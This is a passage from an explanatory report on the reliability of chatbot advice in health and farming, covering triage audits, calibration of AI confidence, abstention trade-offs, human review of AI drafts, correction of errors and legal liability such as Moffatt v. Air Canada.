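The widely reported 51.6% under-triage rate comes from only two medical problems, each written with and without test results. One was a worsening asthma attack, which ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 28 of 32 answers. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it under-triaged in 5 of 32. The researchers also tested four unmistakable emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room all 128 times. Including those answers lowers the rate to 17%. Neither figure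 estimates how often ChatGPT Health under-triages real emergencies, because that depends on how common each kind is among the people who ask.

In the asthma case, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. A patient who read only that recommendation would have waited, even though ChatGPT Health's explanation had identified early signs of respiratory failure, according to Ramaswamy in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

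OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people normally use the product, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They first gave five other models 17 cases of their own. For an asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in 0–24% of answers when they had to choose a lettered option, but in 100% when they could answer in their own words. The exam-style format seemed to cause the failures.

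Their second study, which used six models and the original 60 cases, suggested the opposite. The researchers varied both the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

| Message | Answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| **Original wording** | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| **Rewritten as a patient might write** | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
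| **Rewritten as a patient might write** | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Much of this swing comes from the scale. In the free-text answers that counted as under-triage, the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency room if a test or symptom got worse. The scale has no letter for "today", so the graders, which were also language models, had to put this advice under "24–48 hours". In 60% of all free-text answers, the recommended urgency depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A real patient could have replied, but this test graded only the first answer.

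Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 51.6% figure did not recur consistently across models. This is fair for chatbots in general, but it doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which they did not test. In the asthma case with test results, their six models chose the emergency room in all 12 answers to the original message. ChatGPT Health, given the same exam-style format, chose it in only 3 of 16 answers, so the format alone cannot explain the difference.

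They also suggest a lower figure for comparison. ChatGPT Health made only one mistake on the plainest versions of the four emergency cases. But four answers are very few, and one of the three correct ones was lucky. For the asthma case without test results, it chose the emergency room in the plainest version but in none of the other 15.

It is less certain that this answer was a mistake. A physician who reviewed some of the other models' answers thought seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours was appropriate for the asthma patient without test results. If doctors disagree about the right advice, a patient can hardly be expected to notice when it is wrong.

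How a patient told the story also affected ChatGPT Health's advice. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, its recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when the message mentioned that someone had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. A patient who repeats a relative's "it's probably nothing" may therefore get different advice without knowing why.

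### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Chatbots mostly made the opposite mistake with psychiatric cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 112 cases, which a psychiatrist checked. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%), but in all 23 they still advised an assessment within 24–48 hours. When a separate group of clinicians judged which cases were emergencies, the under-triage rate was 8.1%.

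In 763 of their 786 mistakes, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than the case needed. They did this in 54% of the cases that needed only self-care or a routine appointment, and in 80% of those that could wait up to a week. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to raise the most false alarms.

Some over-triage is sensible. By the cost-loss rule, if missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent visit, a chatbot should send people to urgent care whenever the chance of an emergency is above 2%, even though most of those visits will be unnecessary. But the right threshold is higher for someone who would lose a week's wages to reach a clinic, and the chatbot may not have that information. A patient who has made two unnecessary trips may also ignore the third warning, so frequent false alarms can lead to underuse.

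The figure would probably be higher than 5.5% with real users. The messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision, whereas people who describe their own symptoms leave things out. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot, though the study tested models from eight other companies.

### Why people stop checking

财通社's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026) describes two other Doubao users who, like Wu, came to rely on it. One, a man named Li, asked about the fee for cancelling a flight. Doubao told him it was 5%, and although he could have checked this first, he cancelled without looking at the airline's website. The fee was 40%, so he paid 600 yuan more than he expected.

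The other, a man named Shi from Jiaxing, Zhejiang province, asked Doubao which day to bury his mother. His family had hired a feng shui practitioner, who chose 20 April, but Shi thought that date broke with local custom. Doubao recommended the 19th. When he asked again, the answer was that the 19th was not auspicious after all, but the family had already told their relatives. Shi said he had trusted Doubao because he used it almost every day and relied on it to organise contracts and documents.

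Shi and Wu both carried trust over from one kind of task to another. A chatbot's ability to organise a contract is not evidence that it knows about burial customs. A person who consults a human specialist knows roughly where the specialist's training ends, but a general chatbot answers everything in the same fluent style, so users cannot tell from the answer when it is weak on a subject.

Outcomes can also mislead people. Soon after the funeral, a car accident badly injured one of Shi's relatives. The family blamed the burial date, though no outcome could have shown whether the date was right.

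A study in India found that some people accept AI's decisions before seeing evidence that it works. For *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459. Of those surveyed, 79% were willing to accept decisions made by AI. The researchers use the term "AI authority" for AI's ability to influence what people do without good evidence that it works. Interviewees often forgave AI's mistakes or blamed themselves for them. The study predates ChatGPT, and many people have since seen a chatbot make something up, so its percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

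Wu blamed the app, and Shi and Li sued the company behind it. People who forgive a chatbot or blame themselves rarely go to a court or a newspaper, so these cases don't show that attitudes have changed or that they differ between China and India. If self-blame is still common, complaints will greatly undercount the harm.

### A million users and one mistake

Suppose a million people use a service and 30% of them, or 300,000, follow its advice. The service could be wrong in two very different ways. It might give each person a separate answer, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, or it might give everyone the same answer, with a 1% chance that it is wrong.

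| | Separate answers | One shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number harmed** | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| **What usually happens** | About 3,000 people come to harm, scattered across the country | Nobody comes to harm |
| **What happens one time in 100** | Still about 3,000 | 300,000 come to harm at once |

A service that sends many messages will eventually send a wrong one. If it sends each user 100 messages, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a user has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one wrong message.

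Most real services fall between the two columns. Statisticians describe how far mistakes coincide by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if everyone is right or wrong together. With n followers and an error rate of p, the number harmed has a standard deviation of

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

For a service with 300,000 followers and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of people affected by errors is about 54 when the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0. When ρ is only 0.01, it is about 3,000, as large as the average. Even a weak correlation between mistakes can therefore lead a service to harm many more people than usual in a bad season.

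The audits suggest that a chatbot tends to repeat its mistakes, even though it writes each answer separately. ChatGPT Health gave the same disputed advice in 28 of 32 answers about asthma, although the patient's details varied. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent chatbots the same message three times, the recommendations hardly changed. Users also ask similar questions. On Farmer.Chat, about 20% of question types account for 70% of all questions, so a wrong answer to a common question could reach many farmers.

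Switching chatbots may not help much either. All 15 in the psychiatric audit tended to give overly urgent advice, so a worried user who tried a second one would often get the same false alarm and take it as confirmation. Still, chatbot mistakes are less uniform than a mistake in a text message. Doubao, for example, gave Shi two different answers to the same question.

Errors could spread on a very large scale. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI report described in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). 财通社 reports that Doubao had 382.3 million monthly users in June 2026. Only a small fraction of these users will ask any particular question in a given week, but the Indian government sent its monsoon forecasts to tens of millions of farmers who all faced the same decision.

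The same average loss is harder to bear when many people lose at once. A farmer who loses her crop alone can borrow seed or food from her neighbours, or work in their fields. If the whole district has followed the same bad advice, the neighbours have nothing to lend, seed runs short and local food prices rise.

If a mistake does obvious damage, people can find and correct it faster when it is shared. If 300,000 fields withered in the same week, the sender would hear within days and could warn everyone else with one message, whereas 3,000 scattered losses might look like ordinary bad luck for years. But a fertilizer dose that is slightly too low is harder to notice when everyone uses it, because no neighbour is using a better dose for comparison.

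### From neighbour to neighbour

Advice can also spread beyond its recipients. The lime texts in Rwanda and the daily forecasts in Pakistan had some effect on neighbours who had not received them, while the monsoon forecast in Telangana had no clear effect on neighbours. On this evidence, word of mouth spreads a shared mistake to somewhat more people, but not to many times more.

In all three places the advice was meant to be sound, so the trials cannot show whether bad advice spreads equally well. Someone who hears advice second-hand may be less able to question it. If Wu's neighbour had copied the spraying plan before the sesame died, he would not even have seen the small print, and the app would have had no information about his field.

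News of a failure can also spread and do harm. Farmers in a district who have heard about one ruined sesame field might refuse a chatbot's next advice even if it is right, much as some East African farmers avoid good fertilizer because they believe it is fake.

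## Experiments on warnings, stated confidence and probabilities

Wu, the farmer who lost his sesame, said that one sentence of caution in the spraying plan would have saved the crop. But if the app had put that sentence in every answer, he might have stopped noticing it, or become wary of correct advice too. A useful warning has to make people follow wrong advice less often without putting them off correct advice. Most changes that researchers have tested raise or lower reliance on correct and wrong advice alike.

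Such a change can still help if the advice is mostly right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right three-quarters of the time. With the plainest display of its advice, participants followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the richest display, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. Although they were no better at telling good advice from bad, their share of right decisions therefore rose from about 62% to 67%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

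### Warnings about health answers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people need more than the usual line "AI can make mistakes". Their 500 US participants read the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. For 116 participants, that line at the bottom of the screen was the only warning. The other 384 first read one of four versions of a set of cards.

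| Version | What the cards covered |
|---|---|
| **General** | Risks of language models in any use |
| **Health-specific** | Risks of using language models for health |
| **General, with explanations** | The general risks, after cards on how the models work |
| **Health-specific, with explanations** | The health risks, after cards on how the models work |

Each risk card showed a sample health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one, a person planning a family mentions a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. The explanatory cards covered points such as why a model's statements are hard to trace to a source.

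The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. The health-specific versions lowered it more than the general ones, while the explanations made no clear difference. Participants' self-rated confidence in deciding when to use AI for health averaged 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some loss of confidence was an improvement if the people who knew least about AI had been too sure of themselves. Among people who saw no cards, those who scored lowest on a two-question test of AI knowledge trusted AI most and were surest that they knew when to rely on it. The cards brought low scorers' ratings closer to those of better-informed people.

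The cards also weakened people's preference for chatbots over search engines for medical questions and for help in living with a condition, but had no clear effect for companionship or healthy habits. This is encouraging, because a wrong medical answer can do serious harm. But the experiment measured only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the cards would help people reject wrong answers in particular.

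In their written comments, many participants said that people should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. One admitted that some of the sample replies had seemed fine until the card explained the mistake, and real answers don't come with such a card. Prompts to verify help only people who are able to do so. For example, a patient who doesn't know the right dose needs a pharmacist or a reliable leaflet more than a reminder that the chatbot may be wrong.

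### Showing which answers are uncertain

Showing how sure the system is could, in principle, help users tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas a general warning applies equally to both. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 US adults eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the eight answers were right. Most participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. They could open links or search the web before choosing yes or no.

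One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a bar with one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A fourth saw red shading on the words that the model had generated with the most uncertainty.

| Uncertainty display | Followed right answers | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
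| **None** | 82.0% | 52.8% |
| **Whole answer** | 76.8% | 43.7% |
| **Claims and arguments** | 81.6% | 49.4% |
| **Words** | 88.1% | 41.7% |

No display made people clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Citations had a similar effect on physicians, making them more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. The single percentage made people less sure of their own answers but no more accurate.

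The diagram mainly reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. Accuracy was not clearly lower among people who saw the diagram, so the other group's extra checking may not have improved accuracy much.

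One participant reported verifying the answers carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right, no better than chance. Checking would be even harder for a farmer with a basic phone than for these participants, who had years of education and a search box beside the question.

Some people ignored the uncertainty display because they trusted the AI or because its answer looked complete. Others did not understand where the percentages came from, or noticed that they did not match the quality of the answers. Some found the shaded words distracting. Ignoring the display was sometimes reasonable, because the researchers had deliberately left the model's estimates uncorrected and such estimates are often overconfident. A few people used the display as intended, including one who described checking much more carefully when the figure was around 50%.

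Earlier experiments had mixed results too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites one in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, which helps if the high-confidence ones are right more often. In other work it cites, hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate, and observed accuracy affected people more than the AI's stated confidence. Users who never learn whether the advice was right have only the stated confidence to judge it by.

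### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models how likely their answers were to be right. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so their confidence was most misleading on the questions they most often got wrong.

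In one task, models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. Stated confidence was much more accurate for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Across all versions of the task, their stated confidence was 53.5% and their score was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models.

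ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, many of them newer, on 200 questions with four options each. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses every time and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, at 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, at 0.367. A free service with millions of users may choose a small model to save money, so results for the best models could be too optimistic for the people who use it.

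Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several leading models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but stated only 89% confidence on average. A user would need to know each model's past accuracy to interpret its stated confidence.

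Developers may be able to make models' stated confidence more accurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated internal information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect. Extracting this internal estimate and shifting the stated confidence to match it improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

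Calibrated confidence can still be useless, as with a forecast that gives a 30% chance of a false start every year. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports a similar problem in two small models, tested on medical exam questions using their internal probabilities. Before any correction, one of them, Qwen, was more than 99% confident on 69% of the English questions but got only 66% of those right.

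A simple statistical correction removed most of the calibration error. After this correction, the other model, Jais, had nearly the same confidence on almost every question. Researchers can measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by taking random pairs of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence. Qwen reached 73% on the English exam and Jais reached 58% on the Arabic one, where chance would give 50%. The exams differed in subject and level, so the results do not show that Arabic itself was the problem.

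### When a chatbot should decline to answer

If a system's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, it can make fewer errors by declining the questions it is least sure of. When Qwen answered only the fifth of the English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tested models on scientific claims and biomedical questions, declining often halved the error rate. Declining also leaves users with fewer answers, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question is useless even though it makes no mistakes.

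Suppose 100 farmers each ask a chatbot one question, and it would answer 90 correctly. If it declines to answer the 20 questions it is least certain about, it avoids 7 of the 10 errors but also withholds 13 correct answers.

| | Answers all 100 | Declines the 20 least certain | Declines 20 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 90 | 77 | 72 |
| **Wrong answers** | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| **Error rate** | 10% | 3.75% | 10% |

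Declining to answer questions at random leaves the error rate among the remaining answers unchanged. *I-CALM* (2026) likewise treats fewer answers as a problem only when a system declines indiscriminately.

Whether the middle column is better for farmers depends on how much right answers help them and wrong answers harm them. If each right answer leaves a farmer better off by b and each wrong one leaves her worse off by h, declining is better when 7 × h is greater than 13 × b, that is, when h is more than about 1.9 times b. The next table gives the total for all 100 farmers, assuming that they follow every answer they get.

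| Gain if right, loss if wrong | Answers all 100 | Declines the 20 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| **$10 and $10** | $800 gain | $740 gain |
| **$10 and $300** | $2,100 loss | $130 loss |

When the stakes are equal, declining to answer some questions costs the farmers $60. For the spraying plan that could kill a $300 crop, declining prevents almost all of the loss. But the farmers would still do slightly better without the chatbot, because its remaining error rate of 3.75% is above 3.2%, the point where such a plan stops being worthwhile. The chatbot should decline more of the spraying questions and keep answering most questions on topics such as market prices.

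The gains and losses also depend on what people do when they get no answer. A patient loses little by getting no answer if she can call a nurse, but if she would otherwise do nothing, even an uncertain answer could be worth giving.

A system could also repeatedly refuse to answer the same people while its average error rate looks excellent, because it may be least certain about rare crops, unusual illnesses and languages in which it has had little training.

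A system that declines the right questions in one set may not do so in another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a separate program that decided which answers to show let through more answers with fewer errors on a set of trivia questions. The paper does not present this result as evidence that the method works reliably across datasets. A farm service would need to test its own system on questions from its own users.

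### How people understand probabilities

Probabilities let farmers with different costs make different choices from the same forecast, but only if the farmers understand the probabilities. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) tested that understanding through games with 1,212 coffee farmers in the Indian state of Karnataka, about 41% of whom had finished higher secondary school. In one round, farmers helped a hot tea seller, who sells more when it rains, choose between a village with a 60% chance of rain and one with a 90% chance. In another game, they heard a recorded forecast, such as a 30% chance of one to two inches of rain in the coming week, and advised a farmer whether to irrigate.

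PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* (2024) reports that most farmers correctly chose the more likely forecast, and that they expected rain more often when the stated probability was higher. So most of these farmers could use percentages. The published summary does not give separate results for farmers with the least schooling, who may have found percentages harder to use.

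After a false alarm, the farmers were less likely to choose the better of two forecasts. The games drew the weather from the stated probabilities, so a false alarm did not mean the forecast was bad. A training video on probability improved the farmers' choices at first, but the improvement shrank after false alarms.

The same thing happened in a real phone service for more than 27,000 coffee farmers. After a false alarm, farmers were 15% less likely to answer the next forecast call. The drop occurred whether farmers heard probabilities or only how much rain to expect. It was 36% smaller for farmers whose first forecasts had been accurate, so luck with the first forecasts can affect how long people keep using a good service.

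Extra calls explaining how to interpret the forecasts reduced the discouragement but also lowered overall use by 3%, probably because farmers grew tired of the calls. Surendra (2025), in *Weather Forecasts, Advisory and Farmer Belief Formation*, also registered a comparison of forecasts alone with forecasts plus recommended actions.

Words such as "rare" and "common" are imprecise substitutes for numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that the average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and of "common" from 34% to 71%. In 10 of 12 groups asked about their preference, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. The studies were in English, so they don't show how well a translated message would work.

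A probability should also include the group and the period it applies to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write material for patients, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which omits both. A percentage also works if it includes them.

*Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that people consistently find "X out of 100 people like you" easier than a percentage. Pictures of 100 figures, with some highlighted, help even people who are very poor with numbers. A voice call can include the phrase but not the pictures.

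For farmers, the group can be past seasons. If forecasters calculated the figure that way, a message might say, "In 3 of 10 years like this one, a long dry spell followed the first rains." Trainers in several African countries start with farmers' memories of past seasons and build up to a probability forecast.

Practice also helps people use probabilities. In Zimbabwe, researchers had farmers bet on a roulette wheel divided between good rains and drought. Planting maize paid 5 Zimbabwe dollars in good rains and nothing in a drought, while millet paid 3 in good rains and 2 in a drought. The researchers varied the share of the wheel given to good rains, and maize was the better bet on average only when that share was more than half. Farmers could work with the probabilities once they had time to get used to them. But a workshop or a series of games takes far longer than reading a text message.

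### Telling farmers how much returns vary

Fertilizer recommendations usually come with one expected profit or none, although the price of maize may change a lot between planting and harvest. In *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance*, Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021) tested giving farmers a range of expected returns, in an experiment with 792 households in 99 villages in northern Nigeria. One group got only the general recommendation for the region. In the other two groups, extension agents used an app to give each farmer a dose for their plot. One of these two groups heard a single expected return, based on the current maize price. The other also heard the returns at a low, a middle and a high price, taken from nine years of prices after harvest. In 2017 these prices were about 6,600, 8,100 and 10,600 naira for a 100 kg bag.

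Both groups with tailored advice applied fertilizer more skilfully. Only the group that heard the range showed a clear average increase in the amount used, and not until the second year. Those who had been using less than the recommended amount added about 26 kg of nutrients per hectare, a small part of their shortfall of roughly 150 kg. Farmers already at or above the recommended amount responded less or cut back, as the advice implied they should.

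This is one of the few results in which extra information moved people in different directions according to their needs. But the two groups heard different prices as well as different numbers of prices, so the range may not explain the whole difference.

Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, are testing a similar idea with an AI chatbot. Their trial covers 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages in northern Nigeria, with 60 villages in each of four groups. All the farmers can use a chatbot in their own language through the messaging app Telegram.

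| Group | What farmers received |
|---|---|
| **Single estimates** | A chatbot that recommends the type, amount and timing of fertilizer, with rainfall forecasts and a single estimate of returns |
| **Risk advice** | The same, plus how harvests and prices vary, returns under different scenarios, and profit estimates adjusted for risk |
| **Risk advice and video** | The same as the risk advice group, plus a short video on risk and on how the chatbot can answer questions about probabilities |
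| **Risk advice and game** | The same as the risk advice group, plus a fertilizer investment game with rewards and encouragement to ask the chatbot how likely different returns are |

Comparing the last two groups should show whether practice works better than explanation, since the researchers designed the video and the game to contain about the same amount of information on risk. Every group has the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether farmers are better off with it.

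The trial is due to run until the end of 2027 and has no results yet. Its main outcomes include fertilizer spending, trust in the advice, yields and profit margins. Higher spending or trust would not by itself be a success, because fertilizer is a poor investment on some plots, and a farmer who understood the risk would buy less. As with the lime texts, the researchers would have to compare plots where fertilizer was and was not likely to pay.

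## What users can do about bad advice: checking, correction and compensation

Even with warnings and confidence scores, users have to work out which advice is wrong, and most of them can't. Someone who knows the subject may be able to check the advice before users act on it. If nobody checks it, the service can still send a correction, or users can try to recover their losses.

### What a check is worth

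Suppose a recommendation has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost a farmer $2,000. If she follows it unchecked, she loses 0.02 × $2,000 = $40 on average, so a check that always catches the error is worth up to $40 to her. If the reviewer misses half the errors, the check is worth only $20. With p as the chance of a harmful error, L as the loss and d as the share of errors the reviewer catches, the value is

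p × L × d.

The net value of the check is this figure minus the cost of the check and the gains lost when the reviewer blocks good advice. If right advice would gain the farmer $50 and the reviewer rejects one right answer in ten, she loses another $4.90 on average, and the $20 check is worth about $15. Small risks rarely justify a check. At the same error rate, a $5 review that catches half the errors pays for itself only if the possible loss is above $500.

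Checking advice can also make people more willing to follow it, which can offset the benefit of correcting errors. Suppose 1,000 farmers get separate answers, 2% of them harmful, and 300 farmers follow theirs. About six come to harm. If a reviewer corrects half the errors but the approval raises the number who follow the advice to 600, about six still come to harm. The review may well be worthwhile, because about 300 more farmers follow sound advice.

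### Extension officers who approve AI drafts

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an app for farmers in Ghana. A farmer reports a pest, and a language model drafts a plan using a database of pesticides. Software checks the draft against rules on registered products, doses and growth stages. An extension officer then approves or edits the plan before it reaches the farmer.

In training sessions, officers reviewed 135 drafts, accepted 116 and made substantive changes to 19. Sixteen of the 19 involved the choice or dose of a pesticide. Some edits only added a local brand name or an exact dilution, such as 30–40 ml per knapsack sprayer, so the 14% of drafts that officers changed is not an error rate.

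Li and colleagues treated the officers' decisions as correct, so the study cannot show how many errors the officers missed. A second AI model flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had changed and two that they had accepted. The researchers counted those two as false alarms, but the officers may have missed errors in them. Researchers could measure missed errors by slipping drafts with known mistakes into the officers' queue.

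The study offers more evidence on trust, though it is thin. Of 36 farmers surveyed, 34 agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more. But 33 also agreed that they trusted the app's recommendations, and the study did not measure whether the check changed what they did. Of 30 officers surveyed, 14 said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, so review evidently catches some errors, but the study does not show what share.

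Officers may also have too little time. The officers surveyed supported an average of 1,481 farmers each. If every farmer sent one report a season and each review took five minutes, an officer would spend 123 hours a season reviewing reports, or about three working weeks. Most of the reports would arrive at once during an outbreak, when a hurried officer is most likely to approve a draft without reading it properly.

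To save time, the system stores approved answers and reuses them when the crop, pest and growth stage match and the case is similar enough. In a simulation, it reused stored answers for 59.6% of 1,240 queries. An error that one officer missed could therefore reach many farmers, who would all believe an officer had checked the answer. Li and colleagues write that stored answers go out directly but also that officers validate all drafts, so it is unclear whether anyone looks at a reused answer again.

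### Second sources and small trials

A user without a reviewer can consult a second source. If two sources are each wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one question in 2,500. If both rely on the same faulty web page, the second won't reveal the error. A pesticide label, a farm shop or a pharmacist is therefore a better check than another chatbot.

Farmers can also try the advice on a small area first. If a farmer sprays 1% of her field and waits a few days, a mistake that would have cost $2,000 costs $20, and her average loss falls from $40 to 40 cents. This works when the damage is quick and obvious, as it was with the sesame in Chuzhou. It doesn't work for a fertilizer dose that is slightly wrong, or for a drug that a patient can't test on a small part of her body.

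### Which advice to hold for review

Review is most valuable when a mistake could do serious damage that the user would not notice in time. Pesticide mixtures and drug doses fit this description. Emergencies do too, but a patient having a stroke can't wait for a reviewer. Before using the Ghanaian app, 70% of the officers typically took between two and 24 hours to give a farmer a recommendation. A service could divide its advice like this:

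| Advice | What the service does |
|---|---|
| **Pesticide products, doses and mixtures** | Holds the answer until a person approves it, and tells the farmer how long that will take |
| **Starting, stopping or changing a medicine** | Holds the answer and gives the number of a pharmacist or nurse |
| **Possible emergencies** | Immediately sends a message that doctors have approved in advance, such as "Go to hospital now", and alerts a person |
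| **Market prices and tax deadlines** | Answers immediately and gives the source |

If a service holds an answer rather than declining to give one, the user still gets help eventually. But the service has to recognise which questions are dangerous, and it may miss one if a patient leaves out the symptom that matters.

### Correcting a mistake that has already gone out

Once someone finds an error, the service has to find out who received the advice and reach them before they act on it. The sender of a text message has a list of recipients, but a chatbot's operator has to search stored conversations for answers that contain the same mistake in different words.

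For each query, the Ghanaian system logs the question, the AI's draft, the final advice and whether the answer came from storage. Its operators could use this log to trace everyone who received a faulty answer. Li and colleagues explain how officers' edits update the stored answers, but they describe no procedure for warning farmers who already received the old version.

In 2023, when a customer complained about an error by Air Canada's chatbot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. An update protects later customers, but the published record of the dispute mentions no attempt to find earlier customers who might also have been misled.

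Many people would miss a correction even if the service sent one, just as farmers in Odisha ignored or cut short most of their advice calls. Suppose 3,000 farmers intend to follow a wrong dose. If half have already applied it when the correction goes out, and 40% of the others notice it, 600 farmers avoid the wrong dose. A service could do better by asking for a reply and phoning everyone who doesn't send one.

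### A complaints hotline for sugarcane growers

Services learn of many mistakes only if users complain. *Crony Capitalism, Collective Action, and ICT* (Casaburi, Kremer and Ramrattan, 2019) reports a rare trial of a complaint channel, though it handled complaints about fertilizer deliveries and payments, not advice. The researchers worked with a Kenyan sugar company that supplied about 80,000 farmers with fertilizer on credit. In the year before the trial, 22.5% of plots got their urea fertilizer late and about 4.5% got none.

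The researchers randomly chose which of 1,089 fields, each containing several farmers' plots, would get a hotline. Farmers with access could call during office hours, and operators also phoned them about every two months to ask about problems. Complaints went to senior managers, bypassing the field staff and contractors who were often responsible for the delays.

Among farmers who had registered a phone number, the hotline cut missed deliveries by 4 percentage points, or about half, and late deliveries by 8.8 points. Only 13% of those with access complained. Their complaints apparently also helped neighbours in the same fields who had registered no phone, whose late deliveries fell by 7.9 points. One truck usually supplies a whole field, so a farmer who gets it to come helps everyone there. The estimates for harvests were too imprecise to show whether yields rose.

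One complaint about bad advice could help everyone who would have received the same advice. But a hotline would receive almost no complaints about advice that users cannot check, so a service would also need audits.

Operators marked 91% of the complaints as resolved, but the company did not expand the hotline. Casaburi and colleagues speculate that managers who expected to leave soon had little reason to invest in it, and that it may have threatened contractors' profits. They see a case for complaint platforms independent of the company.

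### The airline chatbot case

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim by a customer who had relied on a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website indicated that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied. The airline refused because another page on its site ruled out applications after travel.

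Moffatt had to prove five things: that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer supplied much of the proof. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one page against another.

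The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. Moffatt won without a lawyer or an oral hearing, 15 months after the flights.

The decision has limited reach, partly because, as Business Law Today points out, it did not come from a court. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether better evidence of those terms would have protected the company. A general chatbot's mistake about sesame is a much harder case than this one, in which the chatbot was wrong about the airline's own rules and the airline could easily have checked them.

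### The EU's new product liability rules

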